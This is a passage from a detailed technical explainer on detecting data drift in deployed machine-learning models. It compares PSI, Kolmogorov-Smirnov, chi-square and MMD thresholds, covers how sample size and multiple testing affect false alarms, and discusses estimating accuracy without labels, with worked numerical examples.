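A longer reference only partly solves this. Suppose day 15 is a Sunday and people place larger orders on Sundays. Only two of the 14 reference days are Sundays, so Sunday's orders will be larger than those in the reference as a whole, and a sensitive test will still raise an alarm. Baier and Dragiev simulated the same problem with the number of payments in the past hour, which rises and falls over the day. The distance between live data and the full training data grew large at some hours, even with 1,000 records in the current window. When they compared live data at 2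 p.m. only with training data from the same time of day, the distance stayed low. An engineer could compare Sundays only with Sundays, though this leaves just a seventh of the reference data for each comparison.

Choosing the size of the current window is another compromise, which Baier and Dragiev also simulated. They drew 10,000 training values from a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a variance of 10, then drew live values from the same curve until step 2,000, when they lowered the mean to 90. They measured the distance from the training data with windows of 10, 100 and 1,000 records. The smallest window gave high distances even before the change, because the average of ten values typically misses the true mean by about 1. The largest window gave steady distances but responded slowly. If the alarm went off when the window's average had fallen by 5, a window of 10 would need about five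 new records and a window of 1,000 would need about 500. Baier and Dragiev recommend the smallest window that keeps the distance low when nothing has changed.

A *cumulative* statistic, which covers everything since launch, is even slower to show a change. Mohandas demonstrates this with 35 days of invented hourly accuracy scores, which start between 94 and 97 and fall to between 86 and 91 in the last five days. On the final day the cumulative average is 93.7, still above an alarm level of 90, while a *sliding* average of the latest 24 hours is 88.6. Anyone relying on the cumulative average would have missed the decline. The cumulative average also responds more slowly the longer a model has been running.

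### Statistics for numbers and categories

Mohandas and Evidently AI both suggest the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for numerical features and the chi-square test for categories. The *Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic* needs no bins. The engineer sorts the values in each window and calculates, for every possible value x, what share of the window is at or below x. If F(x) is this share for the reference window and G(x) is the share for the current window, the statistic is the largest gap between them:

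D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

In the example, 50% of the reference orders are under €50, compared with 40% of the current ones, so D is at least 0.10. Because the statistic depends on order, it doesn't work for categories that have no natural order. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of whether customers apply for credit in a branch, online, by phone or after a marketing call.

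The *chi-square statistic* compares the number of records in each bin with the number to expect if nothing had changed:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

To find the expected numbers, the engineer pools the two windows. Of the 2,000 orders, 900 are small, so each window should have 450. The reference window has 500 and the current window has 400. The results for all three bins in both windows add up to 31.1. If there were no drift, a value above 5.99 would turn up only 5% of the time.

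The *p-value* is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if both windows came from the same distribution. With a threshold of 0.05, 5% of tests on unchanged data will raise an alarm. Evidently AI describes the p-value as a "measure of confidence", which is fine as long as nobody takes it for a measure of size, since a tiny change in a large window can have a much lower p-value than a big change in a small one.

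PSI measures size, as do several other distances. The *Jensen-Shannon distance* compares each window with the average of the two. If m is a bin's average share, (p + q) / 2, the *divergence* is

½ Σ p × log(p / m) + ½ Σ q × log(q / m)

and the distance is its square root. With base-2 logarithms, both run from 0 for identical windows to 1 for windows with nothing in common. For the order totals the divergence is 0.011 and the distance is 0.11. An engineer who copies a threshold for one and applies it to the other will therefore be badly wrong.

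The *Wasserstein distance*, which Baier and Dragiev use, is the average distance that records would have to move to turn one window into the other. Unlike PSI, it depends on how far the values have shifted. Suppose four evenly spaced bins each hold 25% of orders. If 5% of all orders leave the lowest bin, the PSI is the same whether they go to the next bin up or to the highest, but the Wasserstein distance is about three times as large if they go to the highest. But the distance is measured in the feature's units, so a distance of 10 in euros becomes 1,000 in cents, and each feature needs its own threshold.

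du Pisanie and colleagues propose two more measures. The *overlap* adds up the smaller of the two shares in each bin. For the order totals it is 40% + 30% + 20%, so the two windows have 90% in common, which is easy to explain to a manager. Their *weighted effect size* divides the change in each bin's share by √(q(1 − q)), its natural variability, and then averages the results, giving more weight to larger bins. They suggest treating anything above 0.1 as a change of practical importance.

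The table applies four of these measures to the same 2,000 orders.

| Statistic | Result | Threshold | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0.063 | 0.1, by custom | No |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 0.10 | 0.061, for 5% false alarms | Yes |
| Chi-square | 31.1 | 5.99, for 5% false alarms | Yes |
| Weighted effect size | 0.15 | 0.1, suggested by du Pisanie and colleagues | Yes |

The results don't contradict each other. The middle two show that the orders have almost certainly changed. Each of the other two depends on a different judgment about how much change is worth attention.

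### Where 0.1 and 0.25 come from

The customary PSI levels come from credit scoring. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace both the name and the levels to a 1994 book by Lewis. Banks wanted to know whether current loan applicants still resembled the people whose records were used to build a scorecard, a model that estimates the risk of default. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 requires no action, one between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and one above 0.25 may mean the bank has to rebuild the scorecard. Potgieter and colleagues point out that Lewis did not tie these levels to a particular size of shift or allow for chance.

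PSI became an industry standard for checking the stability of default ratings. Folpmers, in *Probability of Default Pros and Cons of the Population Stability Index*, writes that supervisors do not usually require it but that many favour it, including the European Central Bank. The levels spread from banking to general software, sometimes with a small change. Alibaba Cloud's *Population Stability Index*, which documents a component of the company's machine learning service, gives 0.1 and 0.25. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data quality measures for medical AI, both give 0.1 and 0.2. A PSI of 0.22 is therefore a moderate change by Alibaba Cloud's levels but a severe one by Minitab's.

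A formula in *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* helps explain the levels. If a feature follows a bell curve and only its average moves, the theoretical PSI, before any binning, is the square of the shift in standard deviations. A PSI of 0.1 then means a shift of about a third of a standard deviation, and 0.25 means a shift of half. If customers' ages average 40 with a standard deviation of 12, the average would have to reach about 44 to cross the lower level and 46 to cross the upper one. That is a big change for a customer base, but only some models would perform much worse after it. The paper therefore advises against using a common cut-off. Minitab also suggests adjusting its levels according to how well they match changes in a model's performance.

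### Why a threshold needs a sample size

Even if nothing has changed, two windows never have exactly the same shares, so the PSI is always a little above zero. How far above depends on the number of records. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, a dissertation at Western Michigan University, objected that people used the customary levels without knowing how often they caused false alarms or missed real changes. Yurdakul and Joshua Naranjo, who supervised the dissertation, published the solution in a 2020 paper. With N records in the reference window, M in the current window and B bins, and no drift, the PSI behaves roughly like

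(1/N + 1/M) × χ² with B − 1 degrees of freedom

A chi-square variable with B − 1 *degrees of freedom* is a random quantity whose average is B − 1. The degrees of freedom are one fewer than the number of bins, B, because the shares must add up to 100%, so the last share follows from the others. The underlying mathematics is older, and Potgieter and colleagues credit a book by Solomon Kullback for the version with a fixed reference.

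With ten bins and 100 records in each window, the average PSI without drift is (1/100 + 1/100) × 9, or 0.18. By the same formula, about 83% of such tests would exceed 0.1 and about 19% would exceed 0.25, so an engineer who follows the custom would investigate a stable feature most of the time.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold already takes the number of records into account. For a false alarm rate of 5% it is roughly

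1.36 × √(1/N + 1/M)

The next table shows what both formulas give as the windows grow, with ten bins for the PSI.

| Records in each window | Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold (5%) | Average PSI without drift | PSI threshold (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.018 | 0.034 |
| 10,000 | 0.019 | 0.0018 | 0.0034 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0019 | 0.000018 | 0.000034 |

The meaning of the PSI of 0.063 from the order totals therefore depends on the number of orders in each window. That test had three bins, for which the 5% threshold is 0.12 with 100 orders per window and 0.012 with 1,000. The result could easily be chance with 100 orders but is strong evidence of a change with 1,000, though the customary interpretation is the same for both.

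The part of the PSI that is due to chance shrinks as the sample grows. If there is real drift, the PSI settles at the true difference between the distributions. Minitab incorrectly says that PSI tends to increase with sample size, and that larger thresholds may therefore be appropriate for larger samples.

Potgieter and colleagues checked the customary levels with a million simulated data sets for each setting. They treated the reference shares as exact, which makes 50 current records equivalent to 100 in each of two windows. With ten bins, 50 records and no drift, the PSI reached 0.25 in 23.6% of cases. The chi-square formula, which is less accurate for small samples, gives 19%. With 100 records, the simulated rate fell to 0.9%. Small samples are common in this field, and Potgieter and colleagues cite annual reports from three South African banking groups as evidence of loan portfolios with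 fewer than 100 borrowers.

Potgieter and colleagues also simulated a real shift with a true PSI of 0.1. With ten bins, the measured PSI reached 0.25 in 54.6% of cases with 50 records, but in only 0.03% with 500. The low rate at 500 records is what the rule should produce, because Lewis's threshold for a rebuild is 0.25 and, with enough data, a true PSI of 0.1 will give a result close to 0.1. They instead present it as a failure to detect a moderate shift in larger samples. The 54.6% is more surprising, because it means that more than half of banks with 50 records and this shift would rebuild a scorecard that only needs investigation under the rule.

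Large windows cause the opposite problem for tests based on p-values, which then flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine 100,000 customers, half of them men, followed by another 100,000 of whom 50.5% are men. Hardly any banker would care about this change, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15% and so rejects stability at any usual level. They, too, treated the reference, here the first 100,000 customers, as exact. If those customers are also a sample, the p-value is about 2.5%, which would still set off an alarm at the 5% level. With a million customers in each group, the test would set off an alarm at any reasonable level.

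Evidently AI's advice fits these figures. It recommends statistical tests for smaller data sets with a few important features, and distance measures for large ones. In a large window, chance has almost no effect on the distance, so the threshold can be based only on how much change matters. Huyen and Evidently AI also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a difference is probably serious if a small sample is enough to detect it. This rule helps judge the size of a change but not its consequences. If 0.5% of orders start coming from a country where the model is always wrong, it will take a large sample to detect the change.

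### Setting a threshold by simulation

An engineer doesn't need a formula to find the false alarm rate. du Pisanie and colleagues give a recipe that works for any statistic on binned data:

1. Draw as many records as the current window holds, at random, using the reference shares.
2. Calculate the statistic for this invented window.
3. Repeat many times and sort the results.
4. Take the value that 95% of the results fall below as the threshold.

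Unchanged data will then exceed the threshold about 5% of the time. To see how often the test would miss a meaningful shift, the engineer can repeat the exercise with shares that have changed by an amount that would matter and count how many results exceed the threshold. If only a third do, the window is too small to detect that shift reliably. This second step takes a few extra lines of code, and the team must specify what size of change matters.

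Potgieter and colleagues build that decision into the test. Their *population resemblance statistic* is the chi-square statistic divided by the number of records. They test whether any bin's share has moved by more than a tolerated amount, δ, rather than whether it has changed at all. They use two thresholds. One limits the risk of rebuilding a model when the shift is within δ, and the other limits the risk of doing nothing when the shift has reached a chosen multiple of δ. When the statistic falls between them, the bank keeps the model and watches it more closely.

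The idea is good, but the way Potgieter and colleagues recommend choosing δ undermines it. They set δ as a multiple of the *standard error*, the amount by which a bin's share typically varies by chance, which shrinks as the sample grows. With their settings and 50 borrowers in five equal categories, the first boundary is a shift of about two borrowers per category, or a fifth of the ten expected. With 10,000 borrowers in 20 categories, it is about 15 out of 500, or 3%. A bank with a million borrowers in 20 categories would tolerate a shift of only 0.3%, so it would again raise alarms over trivial changes. The tolerance ought to depend on what a shift would cost the bank, not on how many customers it has. Potgieter and colleagues do say that their choice of δ is only one possibility.

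These calculations all assume that the records are independent. Real records often aren't, because one customer may place several orders and a sale may attract thousands of similar shoppers on the same afternoon. A window of 1,000 orders may then contain only as much information as a few hundred independent ones, and false alarms will be more frequent than calculated. One remedy is to calculate the statistic for pairs of past weeks in which the model is known to have worked well, and set the threshold above nearly all of the results.

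### Hundreds of features at once

Even a 5% false alarm rate produces many false alarms when a team runs many tests. If the team tests 200 features every hour, it will get about ten false alarms an hour, or 240 a day, when nothing has changed. The average is the same if the features are related, but the false alarms then tend to come in bursts, which makes them look more like real drift.

The standard remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the permitted rate by the number of tests. For 200 features, each test's rate is 0.025%, and the team can expect about one false alarm a day. The correction also makes each test less sensitive. With 1,000 records in each window, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov threshold rises from 0.061 to about 0.095, so the change in order totals would only just set off an alarm.

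Brugman and colleagues mention this correction but mainly recommend wider limits. For every feature, popmon tracks measures such as the average in each time slot, which might be a week. It expresses each new value as a number of standard deviations from the measure's reference average, based on how much the measure varied during the reference period. By default, a value more than 4 standard deviations away triggers a yellow alert, and more than 7 triggers a red one. A feature that always fluctuates a lot therefore gets wide limits automatically, which neither a customary PSI level nor a p-value provides.

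If the measures followed a bell curve exactly, only about 0.006% of stable values would be more than 4 standard deviations from the average. Brugman and colleagues warn that real measures usually have more extreme values than that. They cite Chebyshev's inequality, under which up to 1/k² of values can lie k or more standard deviations from the average. For k = 4 that is 6.25%, so in the worst case 200 features would produce 12 or 13 yellow alerts per time slot.

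The choice of reference also affects these limits. popmon's rolling reference uses the previous ten time slots by default, and ten values give only a rough estimate of how much a measure varies. Even if stable values follow a perfect bell curve, about 0.4% of them would cross the yellow limit, roughly 65 times the textbook figure. popmon's overall default is to compare each slot with the entire data set, including the slot itself. Among 17 or fewer values, none can be more than 4 standard deviations from an average that includes it, so a team with four months of weekly data would never see an alert for a single bad week, however bad it was.

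### How the tests compare in experiments

Statisticians have mostly compared drift tests on simulated data, where they know whether anything has changed. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, compared PSI with the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an asymmetric measure related to PSI. They generated default probabilities from three financial models and used chi-square thresholds intended to give a 5% false alarm rate. The Jensen-Shannon divergence came closest to that rate, but with 200 records in each window it detected 27% of the real changes, compared with 32% for the other two.

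Part of that gap may be due to the false alarm rates, since a test that raises more alarms on stable data will usually catch more real changes too. For monitoring, it matters more that all three tests missed at least two-thirds of the changes with 200 records on each side. Karasan and Hekimoğlu found that the differences between the measures disappear in large samples, so a team would gain more from collecting more records than from switching statistics.

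The choice of bins can determine whether the population stability index (PSI) can be calculated at all. PSI uses the logarithm of p / q, the ratio of a bin's shares in the two windows, which is undefined if the bin is empty in either window. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* reports 1,800 simulations comparing 1,000 values from a bell curve with 50, 100 or 1,000 values from a second curve, whose average was between 0 and 2.5 standard deviations away. When a standard Python routine chose the bins, PSI could be calculated in only four simulations. Using four wide bins mostly fixed the problem, though it remained common for small samples and large shifts.

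The paper's solution is to add a tiny amount to every share inside the logarithm. This always gives a number, but when a bin is empty, that number depends partly on the amount added. Engineers can avoid most empty bins by choosing edges that put an equal share of the reference data in each bin, such as ten bins with 10% each. For categorical data, a value that has never occurred before, such as a new payment method, should trigger a separate alarm, which needs no statistic.

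Brugman and colleagues tested popmon on eight artificial data sets with known shifts and report that it identified the right features and periods in all of them. They don't report how many false alarms it raised, so we can't tell much from this result about how it would perform on 200 live features. One data set, Hyperplane, contains pure concept drift. popmon detected it by tracking how well a model's predictions matched the true labels, which a team whose labels arrive late couldn't do.

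### Related features, text and images

Testing features one at a time can miss a change in how they relate to each other. Suppose half of all orders are large and half come from new customers, and at first the two are unrelated. Later, all the large orders come from new customers. Each feature is still split 50/50, so testing either one alone can't detect the change, but the lender's risk may be very different. Baier and Dragiev acknowledge this limitation in their own system. Testing every combination isn't practical, because 20 features already form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Baier and Dragiev also doubt it would help much to know that 20 features had moved as a group, since nobody would know what to fix. A compromise is to track a few pairs that matter to the business, which popmon allows.

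This problem is unavoidable with text and images. A single word or pixel means little, so engineers usually convert each text or image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers produced by a neural network that gives similar items similar lists. Mohandas uses a network trained on scientific papers to convert short descriptions of machine learning projects into lists of 768 numbers. Two-sample tests work poorly with so many numbers, so Mohandas then reduces each list to 32.

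Mohandas lists three ways to do so. *Principal component analysis* keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most. An *autoencoder* is a network built to compress data and reconstruct it, and engineers can use the compressing half alone, even without training it. The third option is to use the deployed model's outputs, which turns the test into one for prediction drift. Each method discards some information. The model's outputs, for example, show only changes that affect them, so the test may miss a new kind of text that the model confidently puts in a familiar category.

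To compare the shortened lists, Mohandas uses *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. It relies on a function k that gives a high score to two items that are close together and a low score to two that are far apart:

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Here x and x′ are items from the reference window, and y and y′ are from the current one. If both windows come from the same distribution, items from different windows are on average as similar as items from the same window, and the result is close to zero. If the windows differ, pairs that span the two are less similar and the result rises. To find the threshold, a program pools all the items, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates the result, repeating the process many times. If the real result is larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, the windows probably differ.

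Mohandas compared the first 200 descriptions with the next 200 and got a p-value of 0.06, which was above the 0.01 threshold, so there was no alarm. Adding "UNK" to the start of every description in the second group brought the p-value down to zero. This shows that the code works, but the test was easy because every text in that group changed in the same way. It doesn't show whether the method would detect a new topic in 5% of the descriptions. Mohandas warns that detecting drift in text embeddings is still difficult and that engineers more often apply these methods to tables and images. As of 2022, Huyen did not know of any company that used MMD for monitoring.

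Simpler measures of text can be quite useful. Mohandas also tests the number of words per description and suggests an alarm if more than 5% of words are missing from the training vocabulary. These are one-dimensional features, so the thresholds in this section apply to them directly. An engineer who gets an alarm from one of them also knows what has changed, whereas after an alarm from an embedding test, somebody has to read a sample of texts from both windows to find out.

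## Deciding which drift alarms matter

Once an engineer knows which inputs have changed, the next step is to check whether the model has become less accurate. The engineer can't tell this from a drift alarm alone, because much drift is harmless and pure concept drift doesn't show up in the inputs.

### Harmless drift and invisible harm

Suppose a model predicts correctly for 95% of returning customers and 80% of new ones, and one of its features records whether a customer is new or returning. The table shows the model's accuracy at launch and after each of three separate events, along with the PSI for that feature.

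| Event | Returning / new customers | Accuracy for each group | Overall accuracy | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 80% / 20% | 95% / 80% | 92% | – |
| A campaign attracts new customers | 50% / 50% | 95% / 80% | 87.5% | 0.42 |
| Returning customers change their habits | 80% / 20% | 85% / 80% | 84% | 0 |
| New customers become rare | 96% / 4% | 95% / 80% | 94.4% | 0.29 |

A drift alarm is neither necessary nor sufficient for a loss of accuracy. The campaign sets off a useful alarm, because overall accuracy has fallen by 4.5 points. The change in habits causes a larger drop, of 8 points, but the input dashboard looks the same as at launch because the same kinds of customers are arriving in the same proportions. When new customers become rare, the PSI passes the level at which a bank following the old custom might rebuild its scorecard, although the model is performing better than ever.

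NannyML's *There's Data Drift, But Does It Matter?* gives a rough guide to how a model's accuracy changes when only the inputs change. Accuracy stays about the same if the new cases are as easy for the model as the old ones, rises if they are easier, and falls if they lie closer to the boundary between two categories, where the model makes more mistakes. You can't tell from the size of the drift which has happened.

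### The dispute over input monitoring

Huyen thinks that tracking features helps engineers debug a model but does little to reveal a loss of performance. Teams that set an alert for every feature drift soon suffer from *alert fatigue*. Most of the alerts are trivial, so people stop reading them and can miss a critical one. She also points out that being woken by an alert about a problem outside one's job is demoralizing. Even a team whose tests produce only one false alarm a day will see about 91 false alarms for every real one if harmful changes happen four times a year.

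Santiago Víquez of NannyML goes further, calling it pointless to monitor data drift alone and comparing it to following "a broken compass". He recommends estimating accuracy without labels instead, which NannyML sells software to do. He would use drift tests only after a team knows that performance has fallen, to find out why. Huyen holds a similar view, that drift tests are good for debugging.

Defenders of input monitoring start from the problem that labels arrive late. In a 2021 talk, *Is my data drifting?*, Evidently AI co-founder Emeli Dral presented data drift and prediction drift as a substitute for measured performance. *Expert Monitoring* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) explains that this can work because an event in the world often changes both a model's inputs and their relation to the outcome. A visible change in the inputs can therefore be a sign of an unseen change in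 that relation.

Leest and colleagues also give an example of how a change in features can mislead. A web shop uses customers' ages and recent page visits to predict who will leave. First the shop runs a campaign for young people, which changes the ages of its customers but not their reasons for staying. Then a competitor runs a campaign for young people, who visit the shop's pages less and begin to leave. Both campaigns set off a drift alarm, but only the competitor's makes the model wrong. Without labels, a monitor that checks for changed features can't distinguish the two.

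### Experiments that measured drift and accuracy together

The most informative comparison is *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 existing monitors and a new one on 14 datasets, including income records, hospital readmissions, product reviews and medical images. The models were TabPFN and TabICL, two neural networks that can make predictions for a new table of data without being retrained on it. Each dataset had a known shift and true labels, so the researchers could measure how much accuracy changed. They called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which happened in seven of the 14 datasets. Each monitor examined batches of 128 records and had a threshold intended to give false alarms on 5% of unshifted batches.

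The table averages the published results for three of the monitors. MMD is the distance from the previous section, black box shift detection tests for drift in the model's outputs, and CALD is the researchers' own method.

| Monitor | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on the other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Black box shift detection | 88% | 53% |
| CALD, with TabICL | 95% | 43% |

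MMD detected nearly all of the harmful shifts, but mostly because it raised an alarm at nearly everything. About 53% of the shifts that set it off were harmful, compared with half of all the shifts in the experiment, so an engineer who got an alarm would have learned almost nothing about whether the shift was harmful. Testing the model's outputs worked better, which fits Huyen's point that predictions are closer than features to what a company cares about.

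The 4.8-point limit should be treated with some caution because Nguyen and colleagues based it on how large a fall they could distinguish from chance, not on how large a fall would matter in practice. One of the "benign" shifts, in data from a bank's marketing campaign, lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, and many banks would want to know about that. But accuracy rose in two datasets, by 9.4 points for one set of income records and by 2.3 points for hospital readmissions, and MMD raised an alarm every time on both.

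CALD is meant to measure harm more directly. It briefly retrains the model's last layers to contradict the model's earlier predictions on the new records while staying correct on a small labelled set of old ones. These aims conflict less when the new records are unfamiliar, so an unusually low error on the old records sets off the alarm. CALD raised no alarm when accuracy rose by 9.4 points, but with TabICL it raised one every time on the hospital readmissions. The researchers picked one of its settings separately for each dataset, using data they knew had shifted, which a team with a live model couldn't do. They report that a fixed setting gave similar results on average.

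Nguyen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why no monitor of this kind can be perfect. Any drop in the model's accuracy, if the right answers haven't changed, equals the increase in the share of cases with inputs the model gets wrong. A drift monitor responds to any shift in the inputs, including a shift from some that the model gets right to others that it also gets right. An engineer would need labels to know which inputs the model gets wrong.

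NannyML's *We used data drift signals to estimate model performance* tested whether combining drift measures makes them useful for estimating performance. Víquez used US census data from 2015 to 2018 and three kinds of model to make 580 pairs of a dataset and a model. For each pair, he trained a further model to predict performance from several drift measures at once. These estimates were slightly worse than assuming that performance never changes from its test result. The experiment is weaker than it looks, though, because the further model had to learn how drift affects performance from the reference period, which in some cases contained only a handful of batches, and probably not much drift.

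NannyML's best-known example has a similar weakness. In *Don't Let Yourself Be Fooled By Data Drift* (2023), NannyML trained a model to predict electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, using records taken every ten minutes during 2017. The training data ran from January to mid-October, the reference window from then to the end of November, and December served as live data. Temperature and humidity, the model's two most important features, both drifted in December, but its error stayed within the expected limits. The model had already seen cold weather in the January and February training data, while the drift alarm came from comparing December only with autumn. The example is a useful warning about seasons and reference windows, but one model in one month can't show how often drift is harmless.

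The main experiment to find drift with little change in performance comes from medicine. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. Its model checked them for 14 conditions. A test that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19, with some delay. The model's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients with a condition above those without it, hardly changed.

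Kore and colleagues conclude that hospitals need drift tests because performance figures miss drift. NannyML could cite the same result as another harmless alarm. The alarm was false if the hospital only wanted to know whether the model still recognized the 14 conditions. But the model had no label for COVID-19, so its score on the old conditions couldn't show whether it was still adequate for the patients now arriving. A drift alarm can be a sign that a hospital's accuracy measure has become too narrow.

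The same study gives another reason not to treat the strength of an alarm as a measure of harm. When Kore and colleagues artificially changed the mix of patients, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35 but needed a 30% increase in patients aged 65 and over. They could not explain the difference. AUROC was stable through most of these changes too, though scores for individual conditions moved more than the average.

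None of these experiments included broken software. NannyML used cleaned census data, and Nguyen and colleagues excluded engineering errors from the scope of their method. Drift alarms may be most useful for catching faults like the mix-up of euros and cents, which they can detect weeks before any label arrives. The experiments support Huyen and NannyML's claim that drift is a poor measure of lost accuracy, but they don't show that teams should stop monitoring their inputs.

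### Estimating accuracy without labels

NannyML's alternative is *confidence-based performance estimation*, which uses the scores that many models attach to their predictions. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) describes the method for models that answer yes or no. Two of the four researchers work at NannyML.

Suppose a model gives four payments scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, where each score is the probability that the payment is fraudulent. It predicts fraud whenever the score is at least 0.5.

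1. For each prediction of fraud, the chance that the model is right is the score itself, so the first three payments have chances of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6.
2. For each prediction of "not fraud", the chance that the model is right is one minus the score. For the last payment this is 0.7.
3. The expected accuracy is the average of these chances, (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.75.

The same method can estimate other measures, such as *precision*, the share of fraud predictions that are correct. The three fraud predictions should contain 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3 real frauds, so the expected precision is 2.3 / 3, or 77%. The method also gives a likely range. With 500 payments in the same proportions, the estimated accuracy would still be 75%, and the true accuracy would usually be within about 4 percentage points of that.

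All of this depends on the scores being *calibrated*, which means, for example, that 80% of payments with a score of 0.8 are fraudulent. Many models give scores that are too high or too low. Engineers can correct the scores with labelled data from the reference period, but the correction may stop working when the inputs change.

Kivimäki and colleagues tested the method on eight public datasets, each with a part that resembled the training data and a part that had shifted. They drew 1,000 samples of 500 records each. On data like the training data, the accuracy estimates were off by less than half a point. The worst result on shifted data came from an online tutoring system, where true accuracy fell from 94.2% to 58.6% and the estimate was off by 31.6 points. The estimate must have been too high, at about 90%, because the method's estimates never go below 50% when a model picks the likelier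 answer. A team relying on it would have seen accuracy fall by about 4 points instead of 36.

For the other seven datasets, the errors ranged from 0.05 to 6.2 points. Kivimäki and colleagues describe the errors as small in most cases, but in five of the eight datasets, counting the tutoring system, the error was at least two-thirds as large as the fall in accuracy that the method was supposed to detect. For a model that predicted high blood pressure, accuracy fell by 6.6 points and the estimate was off by 6.2. For one that predicted income, accuracy fell by 1.8 points and the estimate was off by 1.7. The published errors don't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, but if the scores were overconfident, as they often are on unfamiliar data, the estimates would have hidden most of the decline.

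Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024) describe a newer version, in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, that tries to keep the scores calibrated as the inputs change. They first train a second classifier to tell reference records from live ones, and use its output to give more weight to the reference records that look most like live data. In the example with two customer groups, each new customer in the reference data would count 2.5 times (50% / 20%) after the campaign, and each returning customer 0.625 times (50% / 80%). They then correct the model's scores using the weighted records, whose labels they already have, and calculate the expected accuracy as before. In tests on 959 combinations of census data and models, with 36,557 batches of 2,000 records, this gave the best estimates of any method they tried.

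Białek and colleagues say their method may fail when live inputs include cases unlike anything in the reference data, since no weighting can make up for records that don't exist. They say it may also fail under concept drift. In the customer example, a calibrated model's scores would give the correct estimate of 87.5% after the campaign. But when returning customers change their habits, the model receives the same inputs and gives the same scores, so the input dashboard misses the change and the estimate stays at 92% while the true figure is 84%.

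Better statistics can't remove this limit because, as Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different error rates. Consider a clinic whose model predicts flu for every patient with a cough and a cold for everyone else. At first, half of the patients have a cough. Flu is the correct diagnosis for 60% of patients with a cough and 20% of those without, so the model is right 70% of the time. Then the share with a cough rises to 70%. If a cough is as likely to mean flu as before (covariate shift), the model's accuracy falls to 66%. If flu has become more common but causes coughs as often as before (label shift), accuracy rises to 74%. The clinic sees the same share of coughs in both cases, so it needs to know something about the cause of the change to tell whether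 the model has got better or worse.

Some researchers have designed alarms that respond to harm rather than to drift itself. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) describes a method that raises an alarm only when there is enough evidence that a model's error has risen too far. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou and colleagues, 2024) adapts the idea to unlabelled data by using a second model to estimate the error. This second model is trained on old labels, so it too will miss a change in the right answers if the inputs stay the same.

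### Finding the cause of an alarm

When an alarm goes off, engineers can save time by checking ordinary explanations first. Huyen writes that the chief technology officer of a monitoring company estimated that human error caused 80% of the drifts his service captured. She doesn't name the company or explain how he got the figure, and his customers may not be typical, but the estimate fits her view that much of what looks like drift on a dashboard comes from mistakes inside the company. If the estimate is roughly right, most drift alarms that have a cause come from something a programmer can fix.

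If the average order total in a pay-later model drops sharply overnight, the engineer should start with the pipeline. Faults often begin at a single moment, so it helps to compare the time of the drop with the times of recent software releases. The engineer can then trace a few orders from the raw record to the finished feature. Huyen's list of common mistakes includes filling in missing values wrongly and scaling a feature with statistics from the wrong data. A bug in an app can also change what customers do, in which case the records are accurate but the cause is still internal.

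If the pipeline is working as designed, the format of the data may have changed. Another team may have switched from cents to euros, or renamed a payment method. Neither looks much like a change in customers, because a change of units multiplies every value by the same factor, and a renamed category disappears when its replacement appears. Huyen advises recording which version of the schema each feature should follow, because otherwise an alarm may reflect only a mismatch between versions.

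The next possibility is a seasonal change. Comparing this week with the same week last year would have explained the December alarm in Tetouan. A model launched in March has no data from the previous December, but the company may have older sales or weather records. A holiday that moves from year to year needs to be compared with the same holiday in earlier years.

Only then should the team treat the alarm as a real change in the world. The statistics can show which customers have changed, but people outside the engineering team are more likely to know why. Leest and colleagues suggest asking these people in advance about events they expect. Marketing staff might describe a planned campaign, how it should affect customers' ages, how long it will last and whether it is likely to make the model wrong. When an alarm goes off, a program compares the new data with each description and shows the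 engineer the best matches. Leest and colleagues tested the idea only on simulated events, and it can't help with an event that nobody expected. A simple shared calendar of campaigns and price changes would provide some of the same benefit.

A real change might not be harmful, so the team needs some labels to check. Kore and colleagues suggest using drift alarms to decide when to pay for labels, which is probably the best use of an alarm on inputs. A random sample of 400 labelled cases is often enough. If the model is still 92% accurate, the sample will usually give a figure between about 89% and 95%. A fall to 84% would almost certainly give a result below that range, and a fall to 87.5% would do so about seven times in eight. Radiologists can label 400 old X-rays, but a loan that isn't due yet can't be labelled because its outcome isn't known. In that case the team has to estimate accuracy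 without labels, reduce the model's authority for a while, or wait.

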